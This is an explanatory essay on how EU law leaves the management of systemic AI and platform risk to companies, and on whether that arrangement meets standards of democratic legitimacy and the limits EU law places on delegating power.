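# Democratic legitimacy and contestability in companies' management of systemic AI risk

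## What is privately run systemic risk management, and what is asked of it?

Systemic risk management is the cycle in which a company looks for large-scale harms that its technology could cause, assesses them, takes measures against them and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In artificial intelligence, it concerns companies that develop general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can perform many tasks and which other businesses build into their products. It is privately run in that the company carries out nearly every step itself. Public authorities impose the duty and supervise how the company meets it, but they usually do not run the tests, set the acceptable level of risk or choose the countermeasures.

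Two EU laws set out this arrangement in detail. The AI Act of 2024 applies it to providers, the companies that develop a model and place it on the market. The Digital Services Act of 2022 applies it to the largest online platforms and search engines. *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation* (Palumbo, 2026) compares the two laws and concludes that they share a regulatory approach that is new to EU law.

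### Which risks and which models the AI Act covers

The European Commission's *Article 3*, the definitions page of its online guide to the Act, defines "risk" as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must also be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models on record. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable damage to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the line of companies that build on a model and sell the result.

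The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it means the danger that one institution's failure brings down others until the whole system stops working. Carey (2025) points out in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the AI Act's version is wider because it also includes harm from a model's interaction with society, such as damage to democratic processes. Carey considers such risks more speculative and diffuse than the well-documented ones in banking. The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its binding articles, give examples including help with chemical or biological weapons, offensive hacking, disinformation and loss of human control over a model.

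Academic usage is broader still. In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) screened 1,781 documents, kept 86 and sorted the risks these discussed into 13 categories, including warfare, environmental damage and harm to animals. They did not judge whether any of the risks is plausible.

Only some general-purpose models fall under the systemic risk rules. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text in force since July 2026, a model qualifies if technical tools such as benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities. It also qualifies if the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can consider the number of users or the model's access to tools when making that decision, according to its questions and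 answers on the Act.

The law also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetical steps, such as additions or multiplications). A company can calculate this figure before anyone has tested the finished model. A provider above the threshold must notify the Commission, but Carey notes that it may argue that its model poses no systemic risk because of "specific characteristics". The Commission must adjust the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary.

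### The cycle step by step

Classification brings four duties, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces in full. The provider must:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use
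- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

Article 55 contains little on how to do any of this. The detail is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary document that the EU published in July 2025. Until a formal European standard is available, providers may rely on the Code to show that they comply with the Act. A provider that does not follow it has to show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. The Code's chapter on systemic risk, Safety and Security (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), describes a process in which a company first writes its own Safety and Security Framework and then takes the following steps for each model.

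*Identifying risks.* The company lists risks that could stem from the model, drawing on types of risk in an appendix to the Code, information about similar models and past incidents, and any relevant information from the EU's supervisors and scientific panel. It then decides which of these risks are systemic, and must add certain risks that the Code specifies in advance. For each systemic risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could occur.

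To assess systemic risks, the company gathers general evidence from sources such as research literature and incident databases, and evaluates the model itself. It models how each risk could turn into harm and estimates how large the risk is. As part of the assessment, the company also has to monitor the model once it is on the market.

*Setting an acceptable level.* The company applies criteria that it has written itself. In its Framework, it must describe and justify these criteria, divide risk into tiers and outline the safeguards each tier would need. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. Finally, it must describe "whether and, if so, by what process" outsiders, including governments, influence the decision to go ahead. A company could meet this last requirement by truthfully stating that outsiders have no influence.

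*Mitigating.* If the company finds a risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards. These can be safety measures, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, or security measures, such as protecting the model against theft. The company then repeats the assessment, starting from the identification step.

The company must complete the full process at least once before it places the model on the market, and it must confirm its Framework at least two weeks before that date. Neither Article 55 nor the Code's process requires a licence from a public authority, so the company itself decides whether to release the model.

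The company gives the AI Office unredacted access to its Framework within five business days of confirming it, and reports on the measures it has taken. It reviews the Framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if a serious incident or a change in its models casts doubt on the Framework.

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 88*, the Commission, rather than national authorities, has exclusive power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models, and it must entrust this work to the AI Office. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

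### The Digital Services Act and how it compares

The Digital Services Act came first, and its version of the cycle is simpler. The Act applies to very large online platforms and search engines, which the Commission designates once they have at least 45 million average monthly active users in the EU. There are now 28 of them, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026).

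The law does not define systemic risk. Article 34 lists areas that companies must examine, including fundamental rights, civic discourse, elections, public security and public health. Palumbo reads the list as open to additions. The table shows who does what under each law.

| Step | AI Act, for a provider that follows the Code | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and assess | The company, before release and throughout the model's life | The company, at least once a year (Article 34) |
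| Set an acceptable level | The company, in its own Framework | The company, when it chooses which risks to reduce |
| Mitigate | The company, by changing or protecting the model | The company, by changing the service (Article 35) |
| Decide on release | The company | The company, for a service that usually already runs |
| Check | The AI Office, from the company's reports | External auditors (Article 37) and the Commission |

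Besides sharing a sequence of steps, both laws require the company to protect values that have no settled legal meaning, such as public security, and both give it wide discretion. Palumbo finds no sign that a company must reduce every risk it has identified. The company decides which risks to address, and how, under the Commission's supervision.

In this model, which legal scholars call meta-regulation, the state supervises how companies regulate themselves but does not prescribe the measures. Carey uses the related term co-regulation for arrangements in which public and private bodies deliberately share the drafting and enforcement of rules. The supervisor has an active role in both. The Commission can steer companies through guidance beforehand and enforcement afterwards, and Palumbo warns that it may become hard to tell the company's part in a decision from the Commission's. Partly for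 this reason, he calls the companies' powers "quasi-regulatory", and he leaves open whether EU law permits legislators to give companies such powers.

Companies come under the Digital Services Act because of their reach and under the AI Act mainly because of their models' capability, although reach can count there too. A provider with few customers can therefore still have systemic risk duties under the AI Act if its model is powerful enough. A chatbot can meet both tests. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT, the first AI chatbot to come under the stricter rules of the Digital Services Act. Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, reports that the Commission classified it as a search engine and gave its owner, OpenAI, four months to comply. ChatGPT clearly met the user test, since it had reported 159 million monthly users,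 according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026).

Some AI systems are, or form part of, a very large platform or search engine. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, make the risk assessment, mitigation and audit under the Digital Services Act the "first point of entry" for assessing these systems. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

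Another difference is what the company controls when it reduces a risk. A platform manages what its users post and see. In Palumbo's example, a platform may restrict lawful disinformation to protect an election, and the justification for limiting users' freedom of expression then rests almost entirely on the platform's own risk decision. No EU court has confirmed that the law can oblige platforms to do this, and the legal scholar Martin Husovec reads Articles 34 and 35 more narrowly. Palumbo nevertheless found that large platforms' published reports already list restrictions on lawful content among their risk measures.

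The provider of a model, by contrast, mostly manages what the model can do and for whom. This also affects people outside the company, though less visibly. Samwald and colleagues mention aiming to reduce biosecurity risks without unduly weakening useful biomedical abilities. Medical researchers lose a tool if the provider restricts too much, and the public carries more risk if it restricts too little.

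### Frontier safety frameworks

Outside the EU, much of the cycle depends on frontier safety frameworks, documents in which a company sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for, which results it would treat as a warning, and what it will then do. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework. The Framework required by the Code of Practice is the same type of document, except that the EU now prescribes its headings and a public authority receives it.

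Signatures to the Code are therefore one way to see which companies have bound themselves to keep such a document. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

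Many of the 21 companies on the list have no present need for a Framework, because the chapter is relevant only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risk. A company that has not signed may still have a framework of its own. If it offers a model with systemic risk in the EU, it must still comply with Article 55 and show in some other way that it does.

### The standards

A company that decides how much risk other people will bear exercises a power that most democracies associate with public office. Scholars have therefore begun to judge companies by standards first developed for states. In 2018, Nicolas Suzor used the rule of law to evaluate the legitimacy of social media platforms' governance. Palumbo cites his article among studies of how private rule-making can come to resemble the unequal relation between an authority and a citizen.

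The rule of law requires that power be exercised under public, general and stable rules, with reasons given and independent review. In the cycle above, this raises questions such as whether a company publishes its criteria for acceptable risk before using them, applies them equally to all its models, and avoids loosening them when a product is due for release. Another question is whether anyone independent can examine the result. Palumbo adds that a full assessment under EU law would also have to consider the separation of powers and the prevention of arbitrary decisions.

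Democratic legitimacy is a different standard. A decision is democratically legitimate when the people subject to it have reason to accept it because the public can trace it to its source and correct it. That reason can lie in who decides, such as an elected parliament or officials who answer to one. It can also lie in how they decide, through an open procedure in which they hear objections and give reasons, or in the results, if the decision protects people and serves the purposes they care about. Political scientists call these input, throughput and output legitimacy, respectively. A company might do well on results and badly on the other two if its engineers kept a dangerous model under control but nobody outside the company had a say. It might also satisfy much of the rule of law by strictly following clear and stable rules that no public body helped write.

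Three safeguards are meant to bring private risk management closer to these standards. Palumbo names all three as possibilities, without defining them.

- **Transparency** means that outsiders can obtain the information they need to understand and judge a decision.
- **Contestability** means that outsiders can challenge a decision and that those responsible must respond.
- **Participation** means that the public or the affected groups are involved before the decision, when it is still open.

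A company can provide transparency, contestability or participation without providing the other two. Suppose a provider publishes a report saying that its new model can help attackers break into computer networks, that it has added filters, and that it considers the remaining risk acceptable. An association of hospitals reads the report and believes the provider has overlooked the old software on which many hospitals run. The decision is transparent, because the association knows what the provider decided and why. But it is not contestable if the provider may leave a letter from the association unanswered and no authority or court has to take up the objection. If the provider had asked hospitals for their views before it set the acceptable level of risk, the hospitals would have participated, but they might still have no way to challenge the provider if it listened to them and then released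 the model unchanged.

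## Does managing systemic AI risk involve political choices?

In the example above, the hospitals objected that the provider had overlooked their old software. Suppose instead that the provider had known about the software and released the model anyway, because it thought the benefit to other users was worth the danger to hospitals. More testing would not settle the disagreement between the hospitals and the provider, which would be about whose interests should give way.

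If risk management raised only technical questions, competent engineers and an honest inspector could handle it, and the public would have little reason to be involved. Scholars who take a sociotechnical approach think that it raises more than that. In their view, AI risks arise from the interaction of a technology with people, institutions and power, and anyone who wants to assess the risks has to look there. Their case for democratising risk management combines four premises, and individual authors lean on some more than others:

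1. Whether an AI model causes harm, and how much, depends on the social context in which people use it.
2. Knowledge of that context is spread among the people whom the model affects.
3. Deciding which harms count, how to measure them and how much risk is acceptable requires value judgements.
4. People who bear a risk have a claim to share in these judgements.

If all four hold, a company should not make the judgements alone.

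### Social context and who knows about it

In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) take the claim about context from engineers who study safety-critical systems. These engineers call safety an "emergent" property because it comes from how a system's parts interact, including people, procedures and infrastructure as well as machines. A model that finds software flaws, for instance, helps a bank whose staff can repair them within days but endangers a hospital that cannot update its equipment.

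The point also applies to very large disasters. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) criticises the academic study of human extinction and global catastrophe for often treating a risk as only a hazard, such as a volcano or an AI system. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, also considers who is exposed to the hazard, how vulnerable they are, and what harm the response might do. Even a smaller volcanic eruption could be catastrophic if it hit fragile infrastructure. A laboratory test of a model's capabilities covers only the hazard.

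The effects of one company's decision also depend on what other companies do. *Governing platforms through corporate risk management* (Griffin, 2025), a study of the Digital Services Act, gives the example of sexual content. Each platform might conclude that banning it protects children without restricting adults too much. If most large platforms ban it, adults have almost nowhere left to post it, which harms sex workers and LGBTQIA+ people most. A risk assessment that covers only one company's service can easily miss this combined effect.

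The claim about context is hard to deny for harms that arise from everyday use. It is weaker for a model that could guide someone through making a biological weapon, because that help would be dangerous in almost any society, although the state of hospitals and vaccine supplies would still affect how many people died. The claim alone also does not justify democratic involvement, since a company could hire experts to study the context.

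A common reason for leaving risk management to companies is that they know their own technology better than regulators do, but they know much less about the hospitals, schools and offices where people use their models. Dobbe and colleagues therefore want developers to open channels through which affected people can object. They give special weight to dissent, which they define as feedback that is new to the developer and challenges the basis of the design. Data on how customers use a product may never contain such feedback, because some of the people the product harms are not customers.

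*Megaprojects and Risk* (2013), a book on large infrastructure projects, also argues that involving the public leads to better-informed decisions. However, it is harder to work out whom to ask about a general-purpose model than about a bridge, because the model's provider often does not know who will use it or for what, while a bridge's planners know where it will stand and who lives next to it.

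A company can also collect people's knowledge without giving them a say in the decision. Griffin points out that the recitals of the Digital Services Act recommend consulting the groups "most affected by the risks", which presupposes that the risks are already known. The people consulted can add evidence, but only after the company has framed the question. The fact that knowledge is scattered is therefore a good reason to consult widely, but it does not show that anyone else should share in the decision.

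### Deciding which harms count

The case for sharing decisions depends more on value judgements, which a company starts making when it lists its risks. Griffin describes risk as socially constructed. She accepts that the harms are real but argues that there is no neutral way to define, measure and respond to them. Institutions, money and political aims therefore influence which harms end up on the list and in what form.

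Her example is children's mental health, an early priority for the Commission in enforcing the Digital Services Act. Feminist critics worry about posts that promote narrow ideals of beauty, while homophobic campaigns present information about LGBTQIA+ identities as the threat. Some people blame addictive design, and others fear that overzealous protection will restrict free expression. A platform will delete posts if it blames content, or change how it recommends them if it blames design, and it could report either response as reducing a risk to children.

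People disagree about AI in a similar way. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares manifesto-style documents from three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of human extinction, favours technocratic governance and central coordination worldwide. The investor Marc Andreessen puts market forces and entrepreneurs' freedom above collective oversight. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which is critical of the industry, wants marginalised communities to drive decisions. Each account of the danger comes with its own answer to who should be in charge. These views are far apart, though three documents cannot show how many people hold each one.

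A sceptic might reply that people disagree because they lack information, and that research will eventually show who is right. Dobbe and colleagues examine this idea using the philosophy of vagueness. Epistemicists believe that if someone removes grains from a heap of sand one by one, there is an exact grain at which it stops being a heap, even if nobody knows which. A related belief in AI research is that people have definite preferences about what a system should do, and that the system can learn them by observing behaviour.

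Other philosophers think that no description can capture everything about the world. Applied to values, this means every design leaves out something that matters to some people, who may have to reject the system altogether. Still others think that a word means whatever a community agrees it means, so an engineer's formula for "fairness" may match only how one community uses the word.

Dobbe and colleagues find each position incomplete and conclude that mathematics alone cannot settle what "safe" means. Developers face what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls hard choices, in which the options differ so much in kind that neither is better, although the choice between them may matter a great deal. The epistemicists could still be right, and better data may well resolve some disputes about safety, but a provider has to decide how far to restrict a model before the data arrive.

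Even the definition of a catastrophe can contain a value judgement. Cremer and Kemp criticise an influential school of thought, which they call "techno-utopian", for defining existential risk as a threat to humanity's long-term potential. Under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's original definition, a nuclear war that kills everyone is an existential catastrophe, and so is a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. Cremer and Kemp think few people would consider these outcomes equally bad. They acknowledge that an unusual moral view can still be correct, and that researchers need to do far more to find out what the public thinks, but they object to relying on one such view when so much is at stake.

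### Two risks with the same expected toll

People who agree on which harms matter can still disagree about how to compare risks. Suppose a provider can release either of two versions of a model that are equally useful and cost the same.

- **Option A** carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that kills 10,000 people.
- **Option B** carries a 1 in 10 chance of an accident that kills 100 people.

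A standard way to compare them is to multiply the probability of the accident by the number of deaths, which gives the expected toll:

- Option A: 1/1,000 × 10,000 = 10 deaths
- Option B: 1/10 × 100 = 10 deaths

The results are equal, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer either option. Someone whose priority is avoiding any deaths will prefer A, because it has a 99.9% chance that nobody dies, compared with 90% for B. B is the better choice for someone who mainly wants to avoid a disaster too big for hospitals to cope with.

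The difference grows if the provider releases models often. Over 20 releases with independent risks, the chance of at least one accident is about 88% if every release is like B and about 2% if every release is like A. The public would have to get used to accidents with B. It would probably see none with A, but an accident would kill 100 times as many people as one with B.

The provider could break the tie with a rule that gives double weight to every death in a disaster that kills more than 1,000 people. A would then score 20 and B would still score 10, so the provider would choose B. Choosing this rule requires a judgment about how much worse it is when many people die at once, even though the rule looks technical. Giving every death the same weight also requires one.

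It also matters who is exposed. If the 100 deaths in option B could occur anywhere in a population of 10 million, each person faces a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of dying. If the deaths would all occur in one town of 10,000 people, each resident faces a 1 in 1,000 chance. The expected toll is 10 deaths in both cases.

Next, suppose the town's residents are the only people who use the model. They know about the danger, find the model valuable and could stop using it. Many people would consider the risk acceptable. Now suppose the users live elsewhere, and the residents get no benefit and cannot avoid the risk. The numbers are the same, but the residents could fairly complain that others are gaining at their expense.

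Real decisions are harder because the probabilities are uncertain. If the chance of an accident in option A were actually 1 in 500, its expected toll would be 20, and a few years without accidents would do little to reveal the mistake. Cremer and Kemp warn that numbers can make personal guesses and moral assumptions look objective. They cite Bostrom's claim that even a tiny reduction in existential risk has a higher expected value than saving a billion lives. The claim depends on counting huge numbers of people who might exist in the future, so someone who gives less weight to possible people will reject it.

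Calculating expected harm is still useful. If the chance of an accident in option A fell to 1 in 100,000, its expected toll would be 0.1 deaths, and most people would then prefer it to B, other things being equal. It helps most when one option is clearly safer and the same people bear the risk either way.

### Deciding how much risk is acceptable

The safer of two options may still not be safe enough. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) examines this question in drafts of the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those that affect access to jobs or education. These rules are separate from those for general-purpose models, but they raise the same problem. The Commission's draft required companies to reduce risks "as far as possible" and did not mention cost, so it seemed to avoid judging how much safety is worth.

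EU rules on medical devices had already used the same phrase. In 2010, the Commission objected to an international standard that allowed manufacturers to consider costs, and a later version ruled this out for Europe. The bodies that certify devices then reported uncertainty about when manufacturers could stop reducing risk. Some consultants told clients to put their cost calculations in a separate document. These reports suggest that a strict rule can lead companies to weigh costs less openly, though they do not show how common the practice was.

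Companies have to stop reducing risk at some point, and Fraser and Bello y Villarino expect them to stop at the "state of the art", meaning whatever technical standards and good industry practice require. That gives a great deal of influence to standards bodies, in which industry is heavily represented, and to the largest technology companies. In January 2023, for example, the New York Times reported that Google would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to accept. Fraser and Bello y Villarino accept that Google's earlier level may have been too cautious for the public good, but they object to Google changing it to keep up with its competitor OpenAI.

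They prefer a test that weighs costs openly. One candidate is the requirement to reduce a risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a company must take a safety measure unless the burden of doing so is grossly disproportionate to the risk. If a filter costs €1.2 million and prevents expected harm worth €1 million, the company normally still has to install it. However, somebody has to put a value on the harm and decide when a burden becomes grossly disproportionate.

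For this reason, Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that the people who judge acceptable risk need civic legitimacy as well as technical skill. They want regulators with political legitimacy to guide these judgements and affected groups to contribute to them. They also quote the Commission's 2000 statement that judging what level of risk is acceptable for society is "an eminently political responsibility".

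The Code of Practice for general-purpose models is more explicit about this judgement than the draft was, but still leaves it to the provider.

### Where measurement does most of the work

Much of the evidence for the sociotechnical argument comes from areas where people disagree about what counts as harm, such as online speech. Defenders of expert control can reply that biological and cyber risks are different, because hardly anyone disputes that it would be terrible if someone deliberately started a pandemic or shut down a country's hospitals. A provider mainly needs to know whether its model would help someone do this, and virologists and security engineers are better placed to find out than the general public.

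Critics of technocratic risk management concede part of this. Griffin accepts that people broadly agree about harms such as cancer and nuclear accidents, but thinks that assessing the risks still involves political choices. Cremer and Kemp assume that most people want to avoid human extinction. They also recommend that researchers study the causes of catastrophe separately from the ethics of humanity's future, with precise definitions and clearly stated assumptions.

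The reply covers some steps of the risk management cycle much better than others. The table applies it to biological and cyber risks.

| Step | What experts can largely settle | What remains a value judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Identify risks | Whether a type of attack is technically plausible | Which other harms deserve the same attention |
| Evaluate the model | Whether it can perform a dangerous task in a test | How much help to an attacker should cause concern |
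| Estimate the risk | How capability, attackers and defences could combine to cause harm | How cautious to be when the evidence is thin |
| Set an acceptable level | What each level would mean in expected harm | Which level to accept, and in return for what |
| Mitigate | How well a safeguard works | Who should lose useful functions or pay for protection |
| Decide on release | Whether the model meets the chosen criteria | Whether the benefits justify the remaining risk |

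The reply is strongest for model evaluation. Whether a model can break into a test network doesn't depend on the tester's politics, and public debate would not make the result more accurate. The reply is also fairly strong for risk identification, at least for the risks the Code requires every provider to consider.

People who all dread a pandemic could still disagree about whether a one in a million chance of causing one is an acceptable risk in return for faster drug development. A patient waiting for a new drug might accept that risk, while a healthy person with little to gain might refuse. Virologists can tell both how large the risk is, but their training does not qualify them to decide whose interest should come first.

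### What the language of risk can hide

Griffin argues that the language of risk makes companies and regulators less likely to debate openly any value judgements that managing risk requires. It favours people with technical, scientific or legal expertise, and anyone who wants to influence a decision has to argue in the same terms. An affected group will probably get further by commissioning a study than by saying that it rejects the technology's purpose.

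Griffin also argues that this language hides conflicts over distribution. The Digital Services Act refers to risks to "public health" and "public security", as if all members of the public had the same interests. This leaves out the question of "risks for whom". In the illustration above, a report that gave only the expected toll of 10 deaths would not show who benefited, or whether the danger was spread across a country or concentrated in one town.

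A duty to manage the risks of a business assumes that the business will continue, so some questions may never come up. Griffin notes that no large platform is likely to conclude from its risk assessment that it should give up its core business, even though many people consider advertising based on personal data harmful in itself. A provider assessing a new model is similarly unlikely to ask whether anyone should build more capable models.

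In *Risky business?*, Griffin and Fornasari (2025) argue that risk management duties strengthen the large companies they are supposed to restrain. They compare the Digital Services Act with an EU directive that makes large companies responsible for human rights and environmental harm in their supply chains. In their view, both laws rely on procedures that companies developed to protect their own commercial goals, so these goals are rarely questioned.

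The laws' vague terms also help companies. These terms allow many reasonable interpretations, and to prove a violation, the Commission has to show that a company's approach falls outside all of them. It is much easier to prove that a company failed to produce a required document. The first enforcement decision on risk assessment under the Digital Services Act, for example, concerned TikTok's failure to produce an assessment before it launched its new service TikTok Lite.

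Finally, Griffin and Fornasari argue that companies can present harm as caused by outsiders and themselves as protecting the public from it. Their evidence includes the first risk reports by Google and Meta, which focus heavily on "bad actors". A platform that describes harassment as the misconduct of individual users draws attention away from its own design and from how little it may spend on safety.

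These articles make a good case that risk management duties can work in companies' favour, but they do not measure whether companies have become more powerful as a result. They rely mainly on legal analysis, research in other fields and early experience with the laws. Some of that experience suggests the opposite. Griffin reports that the Commission opened five enforcement actions in the first year of the Digital Services Act's risk rules, and she expects fairly interventionist enforcement. She also does not think more state control is always the answer, since governments can abuse it.

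The criticism applies only partly to the AI Act. Providers of general-purpose models also define acceptable risk themselves and can blame malicious users. But the Act ties systemic risk to a model's capabilities, which makes it harder for a provider to treat the danger as coming entirely from outside.

### Who has a claim to share in the judgement

The public has a claim to help make any value judgements involved in risk management because a provider exposes other people to a risk, often without their agreement and without any way for them to avoid it. The fact that a decision involves value judgements is not enough to establish this claim, since people routinely make such judgements about their own lives without asking anyone.

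Cremer and Kemp also argue from moral uncertainty. Every moral theory sometimes recommends things that most people find unacceptable, and nobody knows for certain which theory is right, so they consider it dangerous to let a small group with similar views decide which risks humanity should take. They are criticizing a research field with close ties to wealthy donors and a few elite universities, but the argument also applies to a handful of companies. However, it supports variety among decision-makers, and a company could achieve some of that variety by hiring people with different views, so only the claim of those at risk explains why people outside the company should have a say.

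*Megaprojects and Risk* supports public involvement on democratic and practical grounds, and warns that organised stakeholders do not always represent the public adequately. This problem is especially serious for systemic AI risk because almost everyone may be exposed. A few associations at a meeting cannot represent all these people, some of whom live outside the EU and cannot vote there.

People who would benefit from a model, such as patients waiting for treatments that its biomedical abilities could speed up, also have a claim. A fair procedure would have to hear both them and the people who fear an attack.

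A share in the decision also cannot mean a veto for each person. If everyone exposed to a risk could forbid it, nobody could build a road or open a chemical plant. The claim is therefore compatible with representation. Fraser and Bello y Villarino combine input from affected groups with a leading role for a politically legitimate regulator. They note that judges, who have constitutional authority, already weigh competing rights, though with some difficulty. An elected legislature could also set the acceptable level of risk itself. The AI Act does not do this for general-purpose models, and EU law has its own test for which political choices a legislature may delegate.

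## May legislators leave those choices to companies?

Legislators had good reasons to leave much of risk management to companies. Providers know their own models best, and detailed rules go out of date. For example, the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, legislators had to add a category of models that the proposal did not cover.

Carey gives an older example from fisheries. The EU regulated the mesh size of fishing nets so that small fish could escape and stocks would recover. Scientists later questioned this approach because it removed the largest fish, which were the most likely to produce large offspring. A law that fixed the acceptable level of AI risk in 2024 might have become outdated in the same way.

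Open-ended duties are also common in EU law. Companies that process personal data, for example, have to judge how much their activities endanger people's rights. In 2022, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, rejected Poland's challenge to a copyright rule that obliges platforms to try to keep unlicensed works off their services. The Court accepted that legislators may write such a rule in open terms, so that it can adapt to change, and may let platforms choose which measures to take.

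Defenders of the AI Act can add that the EU's two legislative bodies, Parliament and the Council, made the main decisions themselves and left only the details to companies. The two bodies chose which models to cover, named the interests that providers must protect and gave the Commission power to enforce the duties.

In *Delegated Powers, Political Choices*, Palumbo (2025) accepts that legislators may delegate clearly defined powers. But he argues that systemic risk management also gives companies political discretion, meaning the freedom to weigh conflicting interests without objective criteria that a court could apply. EU law, he argues, reserves this discretion to the legislature. No Treaty article expressly forbids legislators to give it to private companies, so he has to draw his argument from court rulings on other subjects and from the limits on what legislators may leave to the Commission.

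### Clearly defined powers

The oldest of these rulings is Meroni v High Authority (1958). The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had let private bodies run a scheme that evened out the price of scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steel company, contested its bill. According to *Assessment ECJ Case C 270 12 and relevance for the SRM* (2014), a legal note on a later case, the High Authority did not control how these bodies used their powers, and the Court had no jurisdiction over what they did.

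The Court sided with Meroni and distinguished between two types of delegation. The first gives a body clearly defined executive powers, so that a court can strictly review its decisions against objective criteria set by the delegating authority. The second gives it wide discretion, which can allow it to make economic policy itself. The Court wrote that this second type "replaces the choices of the delegator by the choices of the delegate" (Patrin, 2021).

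Meroni has set the conditions for delegating power in the EU for over sixty years, although *Meroni Behind the Scenes* (Patrin, 2021) calls it one of the most controversial cases in EU law. Lawyers now cite it mostly in disputes about public agencies, but it is relevant to AI providers because the bodies in the original case were private.

In 2014, the Court upheld the power of the EU's financial markets authority, ESMA, to restrict short selling in an emergency. Short sellers sell borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back more cheaply. The United Kingdom had argued that ESMA had too much discretion, but the Court upheld the power because various conditions and criteria limit that discretion, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014). The table compares these conditions, some of which the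 legal news service Out-Law quotes from the judgment, with the duty of an AI provider.

| | ESMA's emergency power | A provider's systemic risk duty |
|---|---|---|
| When to act | When something threatens orderly markets or financial stability and national authorities have not dealt with it adequately | When the provider finds a systemic risk that it considers unacceptable |
| What to consider | Effects that the regulation lists, such as whether a measure significantly reduces the threat or harms market efficiency | Mostly criteria that the provider writes itself |
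| Which measures to take | Only the two kinds in the regulation | Any that bring the risk down to the level the provider has chosen |
| What a court can compare the decision with | The conditions in the regulation | Broad terms such as "society as a whole", and the provider's own criteria |

Under ESMA's conditions, its staff still have to judge whether a fall in share prices threatens the financial system, and experts could disagree about that. The ruling therefore lets legislators delegate decisions that involve some judgement, but they have to set criteria that a court can test the judgement against.

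### Essential and non-essential decisions

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows Parliament and the Council to let the Commission supplement or amend the "non-essential" parts of a law, but they must decide the essential parts themselves. Under this article, the AI Act lets the Commission change the Act's computing threshold through a delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block.

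Article 290 does not apply to companies, but it shows which decisions the Treaties treat as too political for the legislature to delegate. If legislators may not give such a decision to the Commission, which answers to an elected parliament, it would be odd if they could give it to a company that answers to its shareholders.

Case C-355/10 provides the clearest example of an essential decision. An EU law on border control allowed additional measures on border surveillance. In 2010, the Council used this power to adopt rules for sea operations coordinated by Frontex, the EU's border agency. The rules allowed border guards to seize ships, apprehend the people on board and take them elsewhere. The European Parliament sued, and the Court annulled the rules in 2012.

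Den Heijer and Tauschinsky explain in *Where Human Rights Meet Administrative Law* that the Court considered the provisions on interception and on search and rescue to involve important political choices. According to extracts published by the blog Migrants at Sea, the Court also found that the guards' powers could interfere with people's rights so seriously that the legislature had to take part. Parliament only had to show that the rules gave guards the power to restrict people's rights, not that any guard had violated them.

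From these and similar cases, Palumbo derives several marks of a political choice:

- It determines how the EU will pursue a central aim of a policy.
- It weighs conflicting interests to settle a problem on which people hold different views.
- It belongs to a type that the Court has singled out, such as a serious interference with fundamental rights.

The first point arose in one of his cases, Dyson v Commission (2017), which concerned energy labels for vacuum cleaners. The law behind the labels was meant to tell consumers how much energy a product consumes during use, and the Court held that the Commission could not disregard this aim when it worked out the details.

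The marks often do not clearly separate political choices from technical ones, because almost every technical rule affects someone's interests and the Court has not explained how much disagreement makes a rule political. It also applies the distinction more strictly in some fields, such as border security, than in others, such as farm policy.

### Why "civic discourse" lacks objective criteria

Palumbo's argument is most persuasive for the vaguest interests that companies have to protect, such as civic discourse, which no EU law defines. Suppose a platform finds that false but lawful posts are spreading before an election. It could delete them, show them to fewer people, label them, pay for lessons in media literacy or leave them alone. The right response depends partly on how a healthy democracy should deal with falsehood, and a judge has no legal standard for deciding that.

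Fundamental rights are also abstract, but courts have interpreted them for decades. A judge deciding whether a measure restricts freedom of expression can consult a large body of case law. There is much less case law on whether a public debate is in good order, because politicians have usually dealt with such questions.

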